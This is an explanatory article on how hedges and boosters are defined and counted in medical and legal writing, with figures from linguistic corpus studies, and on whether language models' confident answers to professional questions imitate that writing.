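# Hedging and certainty in medical, legal and financial writing, and what language models learn from it

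## What is hedging, and how is it counted?

In linguistics, hedging means wording a claim so that it shows less than full commitment. A doctor writing about fish oil and blood pressure could put the same claim in any of these forms:

- Fish oil may lower blood pressure in people with untreated hypertension.
- Fish oil lowers blood pressure in people with untreated hypertension.
- Fish oil clearly lowers blood pressure in people with untreated hypertension.

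The "may" in the first version is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks less than full commitment to a claim. "Clearly", in the last version, is a booster, which marks strong commitment. Linguists call both epistemic markers. The middle version has neither, and readers usually take such plain statements as certain. In *I Think That Perhaps You Should*, a guide for teachers of scientific English, Salager-Meyer warns that readers will treat a claim without hedges as established knowledge.

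Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a single confident answer to a medical, legal or financial question. They learned to write from human text, including text by doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Did their confident style come from that text or from somewhere else?

What a language model learns from hedged writing depends on how developers train it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through a very large collection of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece, usually a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model slightly to make the piece that came next more probable. If "suggest" often follows "these results" in the collection, the model learns to give "suggest" a higher probability there.

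A base model is a model that has been through pretraining only. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a medical question, it might produce an answer, four answer options, or a second question, since all of these follow questions somewhere in its training text. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on example conversations and then reward the answers that score well with human raters or with a model that predicts their ratings.

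The imitation hypothesis is the claim that models sound certain about professional questions because the professional text they learned from sounds certain. For this to be right, professional text must contain few hedges, models must be trained on a good deal of it, and their answers must imitate its wording. The main rival explanation is that the base model hedges about as much as its sources do, and post-training removes the hedges. Testing either explanation requires counting hedges, but linguists have never quite agreed on what to count.

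### From fuzzy categories to scientific claims

Lakoff, the first linguist to write about hedges, was mainly interested in categories. *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) drew on experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank animals by how well they matched an ideal bird. Robins came first, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, while bats hardly counted as birds at all. Lakoff reasoned that if membership in a category is a matter of degree, truth is too, so "A penguin is a bird" is less true than "A robin is a bird".

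The arithmetic came from Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets. A function gives each thing a degree of membership in a set, from 0 to 1, and a sentence saying the thing belongs to the set is true to that degree. On Lakoff's rough curve for American men, a man who is 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3, and one who is 6 feet 1 inch is tall to degree 0.95. Adding a word such as "very" changes the function, so the same two men are "very tall" only to degrees 0.1 and 0.8.

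Lakoff defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". The second half of that definition is a problem because it includes "very", which most people would now class as a booster. In *Differences in Hedging in L1 and L2 English Essays Across Two Genres*, Brooke (2016) rejects the definition for this reason and uses the linguist Peter Crompton's, in which a hedge explicitly qualifies the speaker's commitment to the truth of a proposition. In *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, a dissertation that also counts hedges in research articles and popular science, Varttala (2001) finds some sense in Lakoff's wording. Writing that pickles "can be viewed as" vegetables is vaguer than writing that they are vegetables, but also more accurate, since pickles are a borderline case.

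Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) extended the idea of hedging from categories to speakers. In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, they studied how doctors in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and found a high degree of uncertainty about medicine, ethics and feelings. Their classification, which Varttala sets out in detail, has two main classes. Approximators change the content of a claim: "sort of" applies a term to a case that does not quite fit it, and "about" makes a number less exact. Shields change only the speaker's commitment to the claim, either directly ("I think", "probably") or by attributing it to someone else ("according to her estimates"). A doctor who says "his temperature is about 39" is fully confident of a rough figure, while one who says "I think his temperature is 39" is less confident of an exact one.

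The distinction is hard to apply. The linguist John Skelton thought it held only in the abstract, and Varttala agrees, because a doctor who says "about 39" may well be protecting against error, just like one who says "I think".

In *Writing without conviction?* (1996), Ken Hyland sorts hedges by function, based on his reading of 26 molecular biology articles. Accuracy-oriented hedges fit the claim to the evidence, as when a writer reports that a drug works "in most cases". Writer-oriented hedges, such as "the figures suggest that", distance the writer somewhat from the claim. Reader-oriented hedges, such as "in our view", leave colleagues room to disagree. Hyland stressed that these types overlap. Kranich and Bicsár (2012) found the scheme too fine-grained to use in a count in *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, their study of company letters to shareholders.

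### Doubt, politeness and self-protection

The overlap arises because one hedge can serve several purposes at once. Salager-Meyer discusses a conference paper that ended with the words "our results seem to suggest", followed by a claim about export crops and poverty. The speaker may have wanted to avoid embarrassment if later findings pointed the other way, or may have been unsure, or both. If the speaker was unsure, the hedge stated the position exactly. Varttala adds that "I think that" allows the audience its own opinion and gives the speaker a way out if the audience objects. Salager-Meyer doubts that writers always know why they hedged.

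Writers sometimes hedge claims they hardly doubt. Kranich and Bicsár quote a website for families of drinkers, which tells readers that a person who thinks constantly about drink and repeatedly fails to stop "may have a problem with alcohol". A person who fits that description almost certainly has a problem. The writer presumably chose "may" because a reader who drinks will accept it more easily. An experiment that Kranich and Bicsár report gives some support for this choice. Hedged texts moved readers further towards controversial ideas than unhedged versions did, although readers who found the hedging excessive began to doubt the author's competence.

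Linguists disagree about the main purpose of hedging in scientific writing. In a 1989 study of biology articles, Greg Myers explained it primarily as politeness. Myers started from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory that everyone has a "negative face", the wish not to be imposed on, and a "positive face", the wish for approval. A scientist who makes a new claim imposes on other researchers by asking them to change their minds, and sometimes by telling them they were wrong. A hedge softens the imposition. According to Salager-Meyer's account of Myers, it presents the author as a humble servant of the scientific community, and once the community has accepted the claim, later authors can repeat it without a hedge.

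Hyland gives more weight to the norms of the community. Molecular biologists hedge because others in their field expect them to state claims with a certain precision, caution and deference, and a writer who does so looks like a competent member of the field. Politeness is part of this, but Hyland holds that a full explanation must include the institutional setting. The linguist David Banks went further and argued that some hedging is now simply house style. As Salager-Meyer puts it, journal editors would not take a wholly unhedged paper seriously.

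The two accounts are hard to separate with the evidence at hand. Hedges are rare in the methods sections of papers and common in the discussions. This fits Myers's account, since authors contradict one another in the discussion, and it fits Hyland's equally well, since the field also expects caution there. Comparisons between languages look more promising, because a new claim should threaten colleagues about equally in any language. *The Mitigation of Scientific Claims in Research Papers* (Martín-Martín, 2008) compared 20 English and 20 Spanish articles in clinical and health psychology and found far more modal words and approximators in the English ones. That looks like a difference in norms, but Martín-Martín describes it in Myers's terms, as greater protection of the author's face in English.

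The dispute matters for language models because, to the extent that hedging is a convention, a model could learn where biologists put "suggest" without learning anything about when they are unsure.

### Three ways of counting

The usual measure of hedging is the hedge rate, the number of hedges per 1,000 words. Researchers calculate this rate, or a similar measure, in three main ways.

The easiest way to count hedges is to search a text for the words on a list. A program can do this for millions of words in minutes, but it counts every match, whatever the word means in its sentence. The lists also differ. Lakoff's had about 70 items and one of Hyland's had 130, and some authors include expressions that others would consider the opposite of a hedge. Martín-Martín counts passive constructions and boosters such as "particularly important" as hedges. "The results suggest that" counts as two hedges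 under this system, one for the verb and one for making the results its subject.

A second way is to have people read each candidate in context and decide whether it is a hedge. A third is to train a classifier. People first mark the hedges in a set of sentences, and a program learns which words and contexts go with those marks. The program then labels new text.

Consider this invented passage of 40 words:

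> The trial began in May 2019. Patients may leave the ward after breakfast. A rash appeared two days after the first dose. The rash may be viral or allergic. These findings suggest that the drug could harm some older patients.

Suppose the word list contains "may", "appear", "or", "suggest", "could" and "some", each of which at least one researcher has treated as a hedge, and the search ignores capital letters and word endings. It finds eight matches. A human reader rejects "May" the month, "may" where it gives permission to leave the ward, "appeared" where it describes a rash becoming visible, and "some" where it only gives a quantity, which leaves four. The classifier in the table is of a common type that labels whole sentences, so its result is in sentences rather than words.

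| Method | What it picks out | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | May, may, appeared, may, or, suggest, could, some | 8 hedges, or 200 per 1,000 words |
| Human reading | may, or, suggest, could | 4 hedges, or 100 per 1,000 words |
| Sentence classifier, if it makes no errors | the last two sentences | 2 of 5 sentences, or 40% |

Even the count in the middle row is debatable. A stricter reader could leave out "or" because "may" has already expressed the doubt, which would lower the rate to 75. A reader who followed Martín-Martín would count "These findings suggest" twice.

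Legal and medical texts often use "may" in two senses. "The tenant may have left" expresses possibility, while "The tenant may leave on thirty days' notice" grants permission without expressing any uncertainty. A paraphrase usually separates them. If "it is possible that" fits, the word is a hedge, and if "is allowed to" fits, it is not. But "The doctor may increase the dose after a week" could be a forecast or an authorisation, and the reader needs the surrounding text to know which. Counting hedges in a statute or contract from a word list will therefore include many permissions.

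Brooke measured how often word lists count words that aren't used as hedges. The texts were argumentative essays by students, some of them native speakers of English, and the list was deliberately long. Three raters, including Brooke, read every match in its sentence and judged whether it was a hedge. At least two of them accepted 76% of modal verbs, such as "may" and "might", 73% of verbs such as "seem" and "suggest", 33% of adverbs, 11% of adjectives, and 2% of words like "some" and "anything". Across the four sets of essays, they accepted between 25% and 35% of all matches, so the word list had given a rate roughly three to four times too high.

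That is probably near the worst case, since Brooke's list included words like "daily" and "any" that few people would call hedges. A list of modal verbs alone would give an overcount of about a third, based on the same figures.

The raters did not agree well, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.33 to 0.69. When Brooke required all three to accept a word as a hedge, the share of modal verbs that qualified fell from 76% to 58%. The share of nouns such as "assumption" and "possibility" fell from 63% to 5%, because one rater rejected most of the nouns that the other two accepted. The raters worked from Crompton's definition with no further training, and they mostly saw only part of each sentence. Some words would have been hard to classify under any conditions. "Most students" is weaker than "all students" but stronger than "a few students", so whether "most" is a hedge depends on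 what the writer is arguing.

### BioScope and the CoNLL-2010 shared task

Training and written rules help annotators agree, and the best-known test of how much is BioScope, a collection of medical and biological texts in which linguists marked every negation and every speculative word by hand. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) reports that two annotators followed the same guidelines but were not allowed to consult each other, and a chief linguist settled the cases where they differed. The annotators marked the smallest unit that expressed the doubt, which could be a phrase such as "raises the question of", and its scope, the stretch of the sentence that the doubt covers.

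The annotators marked up more than 20,000 sentences. The agreement figures below are F-scores out of 100, with one annotator's marks used as the answer key. Each score combines the share of the other annotator's marks that match the key with the share of marks in the key that the other annotator also made.

| Text | Sentences | Sentences with a hedge | Agreement on hedge words |
|---|---|---|---|
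| Radiology reports (1,954) | 6,383 | 13.4% | 84.0 |
| Biology abstracts (1,273) | 11,871 | 17.7% | 79.1 |
| Full biology papers (9) | 2,670 | 19.4% | 77.6 |

About one sentence in six contained a hedge, with fewer in the clinical reports than in the scientific texts. The figure for full papers is uncertain because it comes from only nine papers. The annotators agreed on hedges much more often than chance would predict, but less than they did on negation, where agreement reached 90.7 in the radiology reports. When they also had to agree on the exact scope of the hedge, the score for full papers fell to 62.5.

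BioScope also shows that how often a word signals speculation can depend on the kind of text. In the radiology reports, 98% of the uses of "or" were speculative, because radiologists use it to list possible diagnoses. In the biology abstracts, only 9% were. A word list that counts every "or" as a hedge would therefore be accurate for the radiology reports but wrong about most uses of the word in the abstracts.

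Papers also tend to cite figures from the corpus without their context. *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish* (2022) gives 18% as the share of uncertain sentences in BioScope, which matches the biology parts alone. With the radiology reports included, the share is about 16.6%.

Converting a share of sentences into a hedge rate requires an assumption about sentence length. The abstracts contain 2,769 hedges in 11,871 sentences, or about 0.23 per sentence. If the sentences average 25 words, the rate is roughly nine hedges per 1,000 words.

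The first programs for finding hedges used hand-written rules, and according to *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (2011), their developers did not test them on a dedicated corpus. The BioScope corpus made such tests possible. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built classifiers to find uncertain sentences and, in some cases, the scope of the uncertainty. For biology, the teams trained their systems on 14,541 BioScope sentences. The test set contained 5,003 sentences from 15 new articles, and annotators had marked 790 of the sentences (15.8%) as uncertain.

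The best system on biology scored 86.4. It found 87.7% of the uncertain sentences, and 85.0% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain. The missed and wrongly flagged sentences nearly cancel out in a total, so the system would have reported about 815 uncertain sentences where the annotators had 790. Finding the exact scope was much harder, and the best score was 57.3.

Results were worse on Wikipedia. The top system scored 60.2, found only 51.7% of the uncertain sentences, and would have undercounted them by about 28%. Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedges in biology follow fairly simple patterns, while Wikipedia's are more varied. The Wikipedia annotators were also looking for a broader category, which the site's editors call weasel words. These are phrases that sound informative but leave the claim vague or without a source. The annotators' categories included "clearly" and "obviously",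 which are boosters. The share of uncertain sentences in this test set, 23%, is a poor guide to Wikipedia as a whole, because the organisers had picked paragraphs that editors had already tagged for weasel words.

These scores date from 2010, before researchers used neural networks for the task, so they are not a guide to the current limit. But a classifier still learns whatever its annotators chose to mark, in the kind of text they marked. Biology articles rarely use "may" to give permission, so if a classifier was trained on them, its count of "may" as a hedge in a contract would need checking by hand.

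### What a hedge rate leaves out

Even a perfect count of hedges doesn't measure whether the doubt was warranted. "This drug may help" counts as one hedge whether ten large trials have shown that the drug works or nobody has ever tested it. An anatomy textbook with almost no hedges could be right on every page, and a heavily hedged market forecast could still be too confident. Checking whether the doubt was warranted requires comparing the wording with the facts. This is a question of calibration, which is the match between how sure a speaker or model is and how often it is right.

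The hedge rate also doesn't measure how many answers a text offers. "The rash is probably viral" gives one answer with a hedge, while "Viral infections and drug allergies both cause this rash" gives two without one. The imitation hypothesis is about answers that are both single and confident, and the hedge rate is evidence only about the confidence. A model could hedge as often as its medical training text does and still name one diagnosis where a careful doctor would have listed three.

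## How much does medical writing for professionals hedge?

Doctors hedge often when they write for other doctors. In ten research articles from American medical journals of the 1990s, Varttala counted 1,065 hedges, or about one in every 45 words. A later count of articles in British journals, with a different definition of a hedge, gave one in every 67. The imitation hypothesis is true only if professional text contains few hedges, so these figures count against it. But hedges are much more common where doctors interpret their results than where they describe a method, a measurement or a single patient.

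### Research articles in three fields

Varttala compared 30 research articles, ten each from medicine, economics and technology. All were longer than 3,000 words and appeared in the United States in the 1990s. The medical articles, from journals such as *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *Anesthesiology*, totaled 48,305 words, excluding tables, graphs and reference lists.

Varttala read the articles, noted every expression that could be a hedge, and judged each one in context. This avoids the worst errors of word lists, but it makes the count depend on one reader, who had no medical training. As a check, Varttala sent the writers extracts from their articles and asked which expressions they had meant as hedges. Only ten replied, two of them medical authors.

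Varttala defined a hedge broadly, as any expression that shows less than full commitment to the accuracy of a description. This included "most of", "at least" and a temperature range of "25-28°C" as well as "may" and "suggest". Varttala left out the passive voice, which Martín-Martín had included, because it is hard to tell when an author is using it to express doubt.

| Type of hedge | Medicine, number | Medicine, per 1,000 words | Economics, per 1,000 words | Technology, per 1,000 words |
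|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verbs ("suggest") | 241 | 4.99 | 7.46 | 3.90 |
| Modal verbs ("may") | 165 | 3.42 | 5.18 | 1.95 |
| Adverbs ("probably") | 126 | 2.61 | 4.72 | 5.57 |
| Adjectives ("possible") | 107 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| Nouns ("possibility") | 101 | 2.09 | 6.07 | 2.46 |
| Clauses | 67 | 1.39 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Questions | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Other, mostly quantities | 257 | 5.32 | 2.43 | 4.30 |
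| All hedges | 1,065 | 22.05 | 30.65 | 21.85 |

The economists hedged about 39% more often than the medical authors. Varttala had not expected this, since earlier writers had described economists as arguing forcefully. With only ten articles per field, a few unusually cautious authors could have moved the averages, but the gap is large and appears in almost every type of hedge.

The rates for medicine and technology look level only because of the "other" row. In medicine, about 77% of the entries in that row concern quantities, and many of these have little to do with doubt. "Most of the patients recovered", for example, can be a confident report. Without the quantities in that row, the rates fall to about 17.9 per 1,000 words in medicine, 18.8 in technology and 29.2 in economics. A strict count of doubt would be even lower, because some of the adverbs and adjectives also express frequency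 or degree.

This probably explains much of the difference between Varttala's figures and the rate of roughly nine per 1,000 words in BioScope's biology abstracts, where the annotators marked only speculation.

Even on the broad definition, medical articles contain many plain statements. If sentences average 25 words, 22 hedges per 1,000 words is about one for every two sentences, and hedges often come in pairs ("may suggest"). Salager-Meyer cites Skelton's estimate that between a third and a half of sentences in academic writing comment on how certain something is. Training data drawn from these articles therefore contains many hedges, but probably more sentences without one.

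### Where in an article the hedges fall

Medical research articles nearly always have the same four parts. Researchers say what is unknown in the introduction, what they did in the methods, what they measured in the results, and what it might mean in the discussion. All ten medical articles that Varttala studied followed this plan, which makes the sections easy to compare.

| Section | Medicine, words | Medicine, hedges per 1,000 words | Economics, hedges per 1,000 words |
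|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2,687 | 20.10 | 26.01 |
| Introduction | 4,456 | 26.93 | 32.45 |
| Methods | 12,947 | 14.98 | 23.41 |
| Results | 14,101 | 14.75 | 31.86 |
| Discussion | 14,114 | 34.86 | 36.09 |

The medical authors hedged once every 29 words in their discussion sections and once every 68 words in their results sections. Discussion sections made up 29% of the text but contained 46% of the hedges.

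The gap between medicine and economics also varies by section. In their discussions, medical authors hedged almost as much as economists did, but in the results, economists hedged more than twice as often. Varttala points out that economists put much of their interpretation in the results section, while medical authors save it for the discussion. So the two groups may be about equally cautious when they interpret data, and economists may just interpret data in more of the paper. That wouldn't explain why economists also hedged more in their methods sections.

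Abstracts matter because many people read nothing else. Their hedging rate, 20.10, is close to the rate for whole articles, so the medical authors did not drop their hedges to save space. But the abstract rate is based on only about 54 hedges in ten abstracts.

The best-known earlier count is Salager-Meyer's 1994 study, *Hedges and textual communicative function in medical english written discourse*. Salager-Meyer read 15 articles from five leading medical journals, identified the hedges in context, and expressed them as percentages of the total words. According to Varttala, discussions again had the most hedging, followed by results, introductions and methods. The levels of hedging in the two studies can't be compared, because Salager-Meyer also counted emotional intensifiers such as "extremely difficult" and "surprisingly", which many linguists would not call hedges.

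The order of the sections is easier to compare, and the two studies differ on where the results section ranks. Varttala found the least hedging in the results sections of medical articles, while Salager-Meyer found slightly more hedging in results than in introductions. That difference was presumably small, since Salager-Meyer's guide for teachers describes results sections as relatively free of hedges. Hyland found equal rates in the two sections of biology articles. All three found the most hedging in discussions.

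Salager-Meyer argues that discussion sections contain so many hedges because researchers put forward controversial interpretations there and most need protection from counter-argument. A simpler explanation is that discussion sections contain claims researchers can't be sure of. "We recruited 671 infants" needs no hedge because the researchers know how many they recruited, but a claim about why some of the infants were heavier than others does need one.

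### Editorials, case reports and clinical records

Drawing on studies published in 1993 and 1994, Salager-Meyer ranks four kinds of medical writing by how much they generalise. Editorials and review articles make broad claims for a wide audience and contain the most hedges. Research papers come in the middle. Case reports, which describe one patient or a few, contain the fewest because they are almost pure description. One of Salager-Meyer's examples only describes how a four-year-old boy fell from a wall, hit his head, carried on playing and later vomited.

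Cosman's more recent *Hedging in Medical Communication* covers 30 articles about Covid-19 from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, ten each of research papers, case reports and editorials. Strings of several hedges, such as "may be relatively small", were most common in the case reports. This appears to conflict with Salager-Meyer's ranking, but some of the sentences may be mislabelled. Many that Cosman labels as coming from case reports give general advice, for example on which drugs the guidelines recommend. They read like parts of a review, and if they are, the finding fits the ranking.

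Cosman's examples are more useful than the classification, which treats "recommend" and "show" as hedging verbs even where an author reports a trial result without qualification. The examples show how doctors hedged about a new disease. They wrote that findings "suggest" a benefit and that a drug was "likely to be most effective" early in the illness. They never wrote "I think" or "I suppose", and they avoided "somewhat" and "sort of". A model that learned to hedge from these articles would learn an impersonal style, writing "the findings suggest" rather than "I think".

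Clinical records, like case reports, concern one patient at a time. In BioScope, the radiology reports had a smaller share of hedged sentences than the biology abstracts and papers. Salager-Meyer's account would predict this, although the texts differ in subject as well as genre. The radiologists expressed some of their uncertainty by listing possible diagnoses joined by "or". A model would have to stop listing alternatives in this way to give one confident diagnosis. However, radiology reports are a narrow sample of clinical records, and discharge summaries or nurses' notes may be quite different.

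### Newer counts and the question of change

Of the newer counts, Kozubíková Šandová's *… and Our Study Might Therefore Have Been Slightly Underpowered* (2017) gives the clearest rate. It covers 60,619 words from articles published in *The British Medical Journal*, *BMJ Open* and *The Lancet* in 2014 and 2015. Kozubíková Šandová marked the hedges by hand and found 901, or 14.86 per 1,000 words. (The paper gives this as "almost 15%", but it is about 1.5%.) The rate was 9.76 in the same number of words from Czech medical articles, so the amount of hedging in medicine also depends on the language.

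The English rate is a third lower than Varttala's 22.05 hedges per 1,000 words. Differences in how hedges were counted could explain most or all of that gap. Kozubíková Šandová used a modified version of Hyland's scheme, while Varttala used an open-ended definition that included many expressions of quantity. Without the quantities in Varttala's "other" row, the gap shrinks from 7.2 hedges per 1,000 words to 3.1. One study used American journals and the other British ones, and each count depended largely on one person's judgement. The newer count omitted abstracts, but this makes almost no difference, since Varttala's rate without them would be 22.2.

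Two more recent studies, both from 2025, provide less information about rates. Hamidi, Najafi Sarem and Lotfi (2025), in *Exploring Hedging Devices in Scientific Research Papers*, covered all 150 papers that the *Medical Journal of the Islamic Republic of Iran* published in 2024. Three readers checked only the conclusion sections and found 484 hedges, about three per paper. Clinical papers contained 330 of these and basic science papers 154. The study does not report how many papers of each kind there were or how long their conclusions were, so these counts don't show which group hedged more often. Its statistical test compares the mix of hedge types in the two groups, not how often they hedged. Its examples of hedges include "notably", which usually strengthens a claim.

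In *An Investigation of the Use of Boosters and Hedges*, Shafaei and Hosseini (2025) counted 117 hedges and 61 boosters, about two to one, in the introductions of 30 medical articles from 2018 to 2024. They counted words such as "all" and "none" as boosters, so fewer than 61 must have been words like "clearly". They don't give a word count.

Shafaei and Hosseini's figures come to about four hedges per introduction, while the ten medical introductions Varttala studied contained about 12 each. Differences in how the studies defined a hedge, or in the length of the introductions, are a much more likely explanation than a real drop in hedging over 25 years.

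| Count | Medical texts | Hedges | Safe comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salager-Meyer, 1994 | 15 articles, five journals | Percentages of running words | Order of sections |
| Varttala | 10 articles, 1990s, 48,305 words | 1,065 (22.05 per 1,000 words) | Sections and fields within the study |
| Kozubíková Šandová | English articles, 2014–15, 60,619 words | 901 (14.86 per 1,000 words) | English with Czech |
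| Shafaei and Hosseini | 30 introductions, 2018–24 | 117, no word count | Hedges with boosters |
| Hamidi and colleagues | 150 conclusions, 2024 | 484, no word count | Mix of hedge types |

None of these pairs of counts can show whether medical hedging has changed. For that, one team would have to apply one definition to old and new articles of the same kind. The kind of article matters because journals have changed what they publish. Nineteenth-century journals were full of reports on single patients, while modern ones mostly print structured research papers and reviews. If Salager-Meyer's ranking of genres is right, that shift would have raised the hedge rate even if no author had become more cautious.

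The choice of words to count can also create a trend. Counts of "I think" and "in my opinion" would fall steeply as doctors stopped writing in the first person, even if they had become no more certain. Shafaei and Hosseini mention a study in which Rezaei Keramati and colleagues found that stance markers became less frequent in 4.3 million words from three applied linguistics journals. Stance markers include boosters as well as hedges, so the writers may have become less emphatic rather than less cautious.

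### Hedging by rule

In most medical writing, authors choose their own hedges. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and estimate an overall answer, are a partial exception. Many review authors use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, disagree with one another, address a slightly different question or give imprecise results, or if unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished.

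The group behind the system has also proposed standard wording for each rating. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, set out a template in which the verb phrase gives the size of the effect and a separate qualifier gives the certainty. They discuss a review of what happened when patients no longer had to pay for cataract surgery. Uptake was 1.94 times as high, but the plausible range ran from 1.14 to 3.31, and some of the evidence was indirect. The reviewers rated the certainty as low. Under the template, the same finding would read as follows at each rating:

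| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | Waiving fees increases the uptake of cataract surgery. |
| Moderate | Waiving fees probably increases the uptake of cataract surgery. |
| Low | Waiving fees may increase the uptake of cataract surgery. |
| Very low | Waiving fees may increase the uptake of cataract surgery, but the evidence is very uncertain. |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". The third sentence is correct for this review. A reader of the first would conclude that free surgery definitely raises uptake, the misreading Santesso and colleagues want to prevent.

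Separate words describe the size of the effect. "Slightly" means that the effect is small but important, and "little to no difference" means that it is trivial. One example is the conclusion that hip protectors probably reduce the risk of hip fractures slightly. Many word lists would count both "probably" and "slightly" as hedges, but only "probably" expresses doubt, since "slightly" describes the size of the benefit.

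In a review that follows the template, a statement without a hedge means that the evidence is of high certainty, whereas in an ordinary research article it might reflect strong evidence, an incautious author or a copy editor's preference. A model that shortened the review's "probably increases" to "increases" would therefore overstate the certainty of the evidence by a whole grade.

Where a review prints its evidence ratings next to its conclusions, "probably" and "may" appear alongside the reasons for them. A model could in principle learn from such reviews how these words relate to the strength of the evidence, not just where doctors tend to put them in a sentence.

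Before finalizing the template, Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people who produce or use reviews, and reported the answers of the 91 who were not part of the project. Almost everyone agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, but many objected to particular words for low certainty. "Suggests" was unacceptable to 57% of respondents, "likely" to 52% and "appears" to 50%. Some thought "appears" sounded supernatural, and others objected that "may" could equally mean "may not".

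The team had decided in advance to revise any wording that more than 40% of respondents rejected. They dropped "appears" but kept "suggests" as an option, although more people had rejected "suggests". Most respondents (72%) were specialists in review or guideline methods, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. The survey therefore indicates which wordings the people who write reviews will accept, but it does not establish that a busy doctor takes "probably" to mean moderate certainty and "may" to mean low certainty.

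The group had tested an earlier version of the scheme in 2010, and Santesso and colleagues say that authors often used such statements inconsistently. They base this on experience and informal feedback and give no count. They also list phrases that reviewers have used instead, including "limited evidence" and "no evidence to support", which can leave a reader unsure whether a treatment failed or nobody tested it properly.

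Other medical articles use the same words more loosely. A researcher who writes "our findings suggest" in a discussion section has usually not rated the evidence. A model learns both from reviews that follow the template and from articles in the same journals where the writer chose "may" out of doubt, politeness or habit.

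## How much do judgments, law reviews and legal opinions hedge?

Judges hedge less than legal scholars do, and they seldom hedge the ruling itself. In about 1.3 million words of American legal writing, common hedging words appeared 17.7 times per 1,000 words in law review articles and 12.5 times in Supreme Court decisions. Both figures are probably too high, because they come from word lists, and lawyers often use "may" to grant permission rather than to hedge. Researchers who checked each word in context in Hong Kong judgments found fewer than four hedges per 1,000 words.

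### Why legal genres should differ

A court has to settle the dispute in front of it, so a judge who is only 55% sure that a house belongs to the claimant still has to decide who owns it. An advocate writes to persuade that judge and usually gains little by volunteering doubts. A scholar has no client and can leave a question open. An adviser has to predict what a court would do, and a client who relies on an overconfident prediction may lose money.

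Some sentences in a judgment make no claim that a judge could hedge. In *A Positive Theory and Empirical Analysis of Strategic Word Choice*, Hinkle, Martin and colleagues (2012) borrow the philosopher John L. Austin's idea of a performative utterance, which does something rather than describing it. When judges write "We dismiss the appeal", they dismiss it by writing those words. "We probably dismiss the appeal" would make no sense, so a reader can't infer from the missing hedge how sure the judges were.

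Hinkle and colleagues also distinguish reaching a decision from justifying it. A published opinion results from the second process. The judge may have changed sides twice before writing it and need not say so in the opinion.

### Law reviews and the US Supreme Court

Holly Vass has made the most direct comparisons of hedging between legal genres. For *Socio-cognitive aspects of hedging in two legal discourse genres* (2004), she read five law review articles (30,045 words) and five majority opinions of the US Supreme Court (19,578 words), judging each possible hedge in context. The articles had more hedges, but the study gives no rates.

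The two groups also hedged for different reasons. Law review authors often predict how a decision will affect later cases, and they hedged to protect themselves in case they were wrong. One wrote that two legal standards "may cause confusion among district courts". The justices seldom hedged their agreement or disagreement with a party. They used hedges to limit a ruling's scope ("for purposes of the appeal") or to attribute a view to someone else ("in Congress' view").

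They also made concessions to the losing side. In one opinion, the court began a sentence with "While we do not dispute the common sense of this approach" and then rejected the approach because the statute did not permit it. Vass counts the concession as a hedge but notes that it also works as a booster, because it makes the court's position look stronger.

Ten years later, Vass (2014) did a larger count in *Perfect Worlds and Reasonable Men*, searching 20 law review articles (668,983 words) and 73 Supreme Court decisions (600,597 words) for a list of hedging words. Vass reported 30% more hedging in the articles. The published lists give 35 words for the articles but only 26 for the decisions. Counting every listed word gives a gap of 41%, while counting only the 26 most frequent words in each list gives 32%, close to Vass's figure.

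The gap varies a great deal from word to word:

| Word | Law reviews, per 1,000 words | Supreme Court, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| would | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| may | 2.15 | 1.97 |
| suggest | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| likely | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| might | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| perhaps | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| All listed words | 17.7 | 12.5 |

"Would" and "may" often express no doubt, and the justices and scholars used them at similar rates. "Might" and "perhaps" nearly always express doubt, and the scholars used them about three times as often as the justices. The difference in hedging may therefore be larger than 30%. But the articles also contain "uncertainty" 290 times and "probability" 202 times, which suggests that one or two of them were about risk, and discussing probability as a topic isn't hedging.

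*Analysing hedging in legal discourse using small-scale and large-scale corpora* (2015) compares close reading with automatic searching. Vass identified hedges by reading just under 50,000 words from the two genres, then automatically searched nearly eight million words. The results correlated, and Vass concluded that findings from the small sample could be extended to larger ones "to some degree". This supports the general contrast between the genres, but not the exact rates.

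In *Lexical verb hedging in legal discourse*, Vass (2017) added a third genre, dissenting opinions, in which judges who voted against the result explain why. The study covers only verbs such as "suggest", "believe" and "seem". Vass found a distinct pattern in each genre and linked it to the genre's purpose. A later thesis cites the study as evidence that dissenting justices hedge more than the majority, to soften their criticism of colleagues.

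### Judgments in Hong Kong, Scotland and Strasbourg

In *Epistemic modality in translated and non-translated English court judgments of Hong Kong*, Su, Liu and Cheung (2023) examined 200 High Court judgments written in English, totalling 755,633 words. They worked from a list of 112 expressions and removed uses unrelated to certainty. For example, fewer than 20% of the uses of "must" expressed certainty, and most of the rest stated a requirement.

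They found 3,667 epistemic markers, or 4.85 per 1,000 words, and sorted them by strength:

- Low certainty ("may", "possible"): 1.34 per 1,000 words
- Middle certainty ("probably", "I think"): 2.49
- High certainty ("certainly", "there is no doubt that"): 1.03

The first two groups are hedges, which together appear 3.8 times per 1,000 words. The third is mostly boosters, though it includes "apparently" and "unlikely". Counting those two words as hedges would barely change the balance. Hong Kong judges therefore used almost four hedges for every booster.

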